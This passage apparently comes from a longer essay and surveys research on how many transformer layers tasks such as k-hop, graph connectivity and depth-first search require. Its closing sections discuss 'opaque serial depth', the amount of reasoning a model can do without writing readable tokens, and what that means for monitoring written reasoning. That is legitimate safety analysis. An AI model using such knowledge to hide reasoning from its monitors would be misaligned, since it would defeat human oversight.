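Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study a task called k-hop in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. One hop goes from a letter to its most recent earlier occurrence, then to the letter right after it. In the text "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is the sixth letter, and "b" follows it, so one hop leads to "b". The most recent "b" before that one is the fourth letter, and "c" follows it, so two hops lead to "c".

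Although each hop starts where the previous one ended, a transformer can follow k hops in fewer than k sequential steps because it works on all positions at once. Suppose that position 0 links to position 1, position 1 to position 2, and so on, and that every position starts with a pointer to the next. In each round, every position replaces its pointer with the one stored at the position it points to.

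| Round | Position 0 points to | It finds there a pointer to | Links covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 64 |

Eight links therefore take three rounds and 64 links take six. The method works because the other positions double their pointers at the same time. When position 0 looks at position 32 in the last round, position 32 already points to 64.

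Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for k hops. A single hop takes two layers, and each doubling of k adds one, so 8 hops take five layers and 64 hops take eight. The construction needs only one attention head per layer and a vector width that does not grow with the length of the text or k. For a text of N tokens, it stores numbers with about $\log_2 N$ bits of precision.

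The proof also assumes that the MLPs, and the functions that prepare the inputs to attention, can compute anything from the vector at their own position. Real components are more limited, so a real network might need more layers.

The same paper gives a lower limit, which says that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$. It holds under three conditions:

- The width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k, at most as $k^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.
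- The number of hops grows as a power of the text length, up to its square root.
- A conjecture about distributed computing is true. It concerns many machines with limited memory that have to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points, and it says that they need a number of communication rounds proportional to $\log N$.

A group of such machines can simulate each transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, so a transformer with too few layers would give them a faster method than the conjecture allows. The result does not specify the constant of proportionality, so we can't tell from it whether 64 hops need eight layers or three.

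### Finding out whether two points are connected

In a k-hop chain each position has only one link to follow. In most graphs a vertex has several, and a network that keeps a single pointer may follow the wrong one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, extend the doubling method to this case. Their network keeps a table of all pairs of vertices. Write $B_\ell(i,j)$ for the statement that a path of at most $2^\ell$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

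$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some vertex } k,\ B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

A path of up to eight links from vertex $i$ to vertex $j$ exists if a path of up to four links runs from $i$ to some vertex $k$ and another runs from $k$ to $j$. Each doubling of the path length takes two layers. One layer checks every combination of $i$, $k$ and $j$, and the next checks whether any $k$ connects $i$ to $j$. For a graph with $n$ vertices, the whole network has $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 vertices.

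This network is narrow but needs a long input. The prompt uses one token for each pair of vertices, followed by $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is over two million for 128 vertices. The proof also assumes that some heads can attend in both directions, that attention goes entirely to the best-matching positions, and that precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Fifteen of the 18 extra layers only determine which vertices each token represents. A different input format or a less general proof might not need most of those 15, so the 18 layers are not a minimum for connectivity.

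Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for regular languages, patterns that one can check by reading from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. An example is keeping track of five cups while somebody rearranges them. The network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For n symbols, $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough, so 32 layers can handle 64 symbols. The paper's introduction gives 107, but that figure leaves out the rounding up.

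Assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers can solve either problem at every input length, even if the width can grow as any power of that length. A 16-layer network and an 80-layer network must therefore each fail at some length.

Some graph problems need less than logarithmic depth. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) shows that one layer is enough for simple lookups, such as whether an edge exists. Counting triangles takes a number of layers that grows only with $\log \log N$, if the network can use blank tokens. Logarithmic depth is enough for connectivity in undirected graphs, even when the width grows very slowly with the input.

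Shortest paths and graphs with one-way links are harder. Their construction for these problems again has logarithmic depth, but its width grows slightly faster than the square root of the input length. They do not establish how many layers a narrower network would need. Merrill and Sabharwal's method also covers one-way links, and it uses blank tokens instead of the extra width.

### Depth-first search

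A network that can write down its steps can search with very few layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) analyses depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the target or a dead end, then goes back to try the next branch. The network writes down every vertex it visits, so in each pass it only has to choose the next move, going to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and stepping back otherwise.

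Even following one edge is hard for a single layer. The prompt lists each edge as two tokens, its start vertex and its end vertex. Suppose the network has reached vertex 7 and needs to find where the edge from 7 leads. The token for the end of that edge represents only its own vertex, because no earlier layer has added information about the vertex before it. The last position therefore has to collect enough information about the whole list to work out which vertices are paired.

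Ma and Sojoudi turn this into a proof using a two-player game. Alice knows where the edges end, and Bob knows which edge the question is about. The attention heads can carry only a limited number of bits from Alice's tokens to the last position. Alice doesn't know which edge Bob has, so those bits must include information about every edge. The product heads × width × precision must therefore be at least proportional to the number of edges, which grows as $N^2$ in a dense graph with N vertices.

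With two layers, $N \log N$ is enough. For 1,000 vertices, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors. The two layers divide the work as follows:

1. The first layer copies each token's predecessor into it, so the token for the end of an edge now also contains the start.
2. In the second layer, one head finds the edges that start at the current vertex, gives a high score to where they lead, and cancels the score of any vertex already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the vertex from which the search arrived.

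The network therefore always picks an unvisited neighbour if there is one. The construction uses a fixed number of heads, a width proportional to N and a precision of about $\log N$ bits. The vector has to be this wide because the network must distinguish all possible sets of visited vertices. Its only advantage over one layer is that a layer has to carry less information; the construction doesn't save parameters or running time.

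Further layers let the network look ahead before each move. Suppose that vertex A leads into a large dead end, while B is four links from the target. Plain depth-first search might choose A and explore the whole dead end before coming back. A network with look-ahead $H$ prefers a neighbour from which the target is at most $H-1$ links away. Ma and Sojoudi construct networks with k layers, for any k from 3 up, that have

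$$H = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

| Layers | Look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 129 |

So five layers are enough to choose B. The first two layers collect each vertex's immediate neighbours, each middle layer doubles the range, and the last layer chooses the move. The width and precision grow with N as before, but attention must now work in both directions.

The formula gives a distance that k layers can search, but a better-designed network with the same number of layers might search further. The look-ahead only tests whether the target is within range. It does not pick the shortest route or guarantee a shorter search in the worst case.

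### Training networks of different depths

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist. Training might not find them, or might find a better solution.

Sanford and colleagues trained networks with two to six layers on k-hop, using texts of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet and up to 16 hops. Networks with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six layers up to 16. The longest chain a network could learn roughly doubled with each added layer, as the theory predicts. The attention patterns also resembled the pointers in the construction. By the formula, five layers are enough for 15 hops, but the trained five-layer networks did well only up to 8.

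Merrill and Sabharwal measured the depth needed for a hard regular language, which tracks rearrangements of five objects. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest sequence that each depth could handle with at least 95% accuracy, taking the best of several training runs. The results fit the line

$$\text{layers} = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

where n is the number of symbols, with $r^2 = 0.93$. Doubling the length costs about five more layers. The line gives 23 symbols for 6 layers, 55 for 12 and 313 for 24.

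The trained networks needed far fewer layers than the construction. For 64 symbols, the line gives 13 layers and the construction 29. Each doubling of length adds a similar number of layers, 4.8 on the line and 4 in the construction, so the theory predicts the growth in depth well but greatly overstates the depth needed at any given length.

Extra width helped far less than extra depth. With six layers, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 added about seven symbols, whereas doubling the depth from 6 to 12 added about 32. According to the fitted trend, a six-layer model would need a width of roughly 11,500 to reach 55 symbols, which is far beyond the widths tested. The experiment covered only tracking rearrangements, so the figures may not apply to connectivity.

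In *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, Chen and Zou (2024) study tasks whose required depth does not grow with the input. They use transformers with attention but no MLPs.

| Task | Attention layers |
|---|---|
| Memorize a label for each sequence | 1 is enough |
| Find the answer to a question among examples in the prompt | 2 are needed and enough |
| Recognize a pattern such as A-B-A, whatever the words | 2 are needed and enough |
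| Find the answer for a pattern among examples in the prompt | 3 may be needed |

The phrases "night dawn night" and "fear light fear" both have the pattern A-B-A. Each task combines a fixed number of simple operations, such as copying and matching. More examples in the prompt give the network more to compare but add no further step. Experiments agreed with the theory.

The effects of other design choices, such as how a network encodes position, are easy to mistake for effects of depth. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 54 networks, some deep and narrow and others shallow and wide, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With absolute position encoding, the deep networks outperformed the shallow ones in all 18 comparisons among the medium and large models, by up to 11.25 percentage points.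 With relative position encoding, the gap shrank to less than one point.

The paper also derives a minimum error for search trees that are too deep for the number of layers. The derivation assumes that the number of layers limits how deep a tree one pass can handle, so it is not independent evidence for such a limit. The effect of position encoding is more useful here because it shows how misleading a comparison like the one between Gemma and Llama could be.

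### Learning to search

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a six-layer network to find paths in graphs with up to 41 vertices. The prompt gives the edges, a start and a goal, and the network has to output the next vertex on the way to the goal without generating any text first. Difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of links the network has to search to identify the right branch.

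What the network learned depended mostly on its training examples. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two links away. A network trained on these graphs did badly when the lookahead was 5, although it had seen some such cases. The same kind of network became almost perfect when it was trained on graphs in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common.

The researchers altered individual attention weights and traced the effects to find out how this network works. For each vertex, the network seems to store the set of vertices reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance they cover can double with each layer. This method is close to the one in the proofs, and the network learned it without being shown any intermediate steps.

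In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Too few layers can't be the reason, because another network with the same six layers handled 20. Larger graphs were also harder to learn, and adding parameters did not help. Letting the network write out its search made the task easier, but large graphs remained difficult. The paper tested only small networks trained from scratch, so it doesn't show whether pretrained models have the same trouble.

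*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) puts a graph's links in separate training examples instead of in the prompt. The model has to infer which other points are connected, much as a language model has to combine facts from different documents. Success depends on the kind of graph.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) made the training harder and included large pretrained models. Their graphs are stars, with several branches of equal length from a centre. Given the end of one branch, the model has to name the first vertex on that branch. Nothing near the centre identifies the correct branch, so the model has to trace its whole length. They trained each model on a single branch length and supervised only the final answers.

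| Model | Longest branch solved |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer network trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026), with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the longest tried |

In the first three rows, a model passed if it did clearly better than chance with at least one number of branches. Even by this lenient standard, the small network failed at four links, and adding layers, heads or width made no difference. Qwen3 32B, with 64 layers, got only two links further.

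Pretrained models that were then trained on branches of six, seven or eight links never rose above chance. But the best models trained on five links went on to solve branches of up to eight. This suggests the pretrained models had enough layers for eight links, but could only learn to solve them by learning a shorter version first.

The reason is probably that tracing only part of a branch doesn't improve the small network's answers. Early in training, the network learns that the answer must be next to the centre, but it has to trace the complete branch to do better than guess among the options there. The six-layer network's training included short searches, which rewarded the same method that longer ones need. The two experiments also differ in other ways; for example, only the six-layer network could attend in both directions.

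Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can succeed when the examples are well chosen. Their two-layer network learns depth-first search from written traces on one family of graphs, and then works on all other graphs of the same size. But they fix the first layer in advance and train only part of the second, starting from carefully chosen weights, so the proof is far from showing that ordinary training would find the method.

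These results offer one explanation for why pretrained models mostly don't use more layers on harder problems. The layers may be able to support a longer search that the models never learned because their training didn't encourage it.

### Sixteen layers and commitment

If search needed a universal number of layers, these results should show it. The table lists what sixteen layers can do under each formula.

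| Task | Basis | Sixteen layers are enough for |
|---|---|---|
| k-hop | Construction | 32,767 hops |
| Depth-first search | Construction | Look-ahead of 8,193 |
| Tracking rearrangements | Construction | 4 symbols |
| Tracking rearrangements | Line fitted to trained networks | About 99 symbols |

The figures range from 4 to more than 32,000, with no threshold between sixteen layers and seventeen. The required depth depends on the task, the size of the problem, the width of the network and sometimes the number of blank tokens. Jacopin's claim that search fits within sixteen layers can therefore only be true of searches up to a certain size. Finding a rhyme is probably a small search, because the candidates are words the model has already learned and reaching them doesn't require following a long chain.

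None of these papers was designed to study commitment. Most of the tasks have a single right answer, so nothing is left to decide once the search is complete. Depth-first search comes closest to testing commitment, because several unvisited neighbours can be equally good. Commitment in the simple sense of choosing one of them takes one layer or none. The two-layer network may give them all the same score, and the choice then happens only when it outputs one. The networks with look-ahead use a fixed order to break ties in the last layer.

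Jacopin means something stronger, that a network chooses early and keeps its choice. The constructions suggest that keeping a choice is easy, since whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there. Merrill and Sabharwal even have to add operations that delete old values so that they don't interfere with later steps. In a trained network, later layers may well disturb an early choice, but no theorem here implies that protecting a choice takes more layers than finding it.

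A proof that commitment needs a minimum number of layers would have to start with a task that requires commitment. For example, a network might have to pick one of several valid endings and write a line that fits only that ending.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count operations instead of layers. They describe a model's computation as a circuit in which each operation takes one or two numbers. People can read some points in the circuit, above all the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that does not pass through a readable point. If several circuits compute the same function, the depth is that of the shallowest one that isn't unreasonably large.

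Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two additions can happen at the same time and a third then combines their results. Counted this way, a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of at most 9. The first hidden layer contributes 2 steps, the second 4 and the output 3.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth from how the models work. The table gives their bounds for Gemma 3 at the maximum text length. The last column divides each bound by the model's number of layers.

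| Model | Layers | Upper bound | Per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The bound per layer hardly changes, so the number of layers is a reasonable substitute for the bound in models of the same design. This may not hold for other designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built an automatic calculator that overestimates their own figures by about 28%. For a 28-layer model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, it gave a bound of just 4,096.

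In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues proposed a version of the measure that developers could report before training a model. Their main addition is a rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce the tokens by imitating material that people can understand, it must not gain new kinds of output, and nobody may retrain it to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. Text that becomes garbled during later training still counts as readable, so a low value does not guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

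They also allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ operations. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and a text of S tokens, this gives roughly

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

With 1,024 tokens, the result is about 1,140 for Llama 3.2 1B and 1,950 for Gemma 2 2B, the two models in the rhyme comparison. Nearly all of the difference comes from their layer counts, 16 for Llama and 26 for Gemma. These values cannot be compared with those in the table because the permitted operations differ.

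As explained in the first section, a standard transformer can send information from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token, so any chain of reasoning too long for one forward pass has to go through written text.

The doubling method limits this argument, because it lets a network follow a chain of 64 links in six rounds without writing any text. Text is necessary only for problems that have no such shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of computing the output of a logic circuit, where each gate needs the results of earlier gates. Under a standard conjecture, logarithmic depth is not enough for this problem.

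Written steps may be a poor replacement for layers when a problem can be shortened. Merrill and Sabharwal show that adding about $\log n$ layers is enough to solve connectivity, but a model of fixed depth cannot solve it with about $\log n$ written steps, again under standard conjectures. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to follow k hops, unless it is very wide.

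The bounds are also a poor guide to how much hidden reasoning a model does. Qwen3 32B has room for thousands of sequential operations, yet in training it learned a method for only five links. Xu and colleagues argue that such limits support monitoring written reasoning, because models may have to write out any longer plan. That support depends on the training, since a six-layer network searched much further after training on searches of every length.

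Opaque serial depth also depends on the architecture. Running all the layers twice before each token doubles it. A model that feeds its internal vectors back for 1,000 steps without writing anything multiplies it by 1,000. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning above 17,000 on their measure, and the values have grown slowly in recent years. Companies do not publish figures for their closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.
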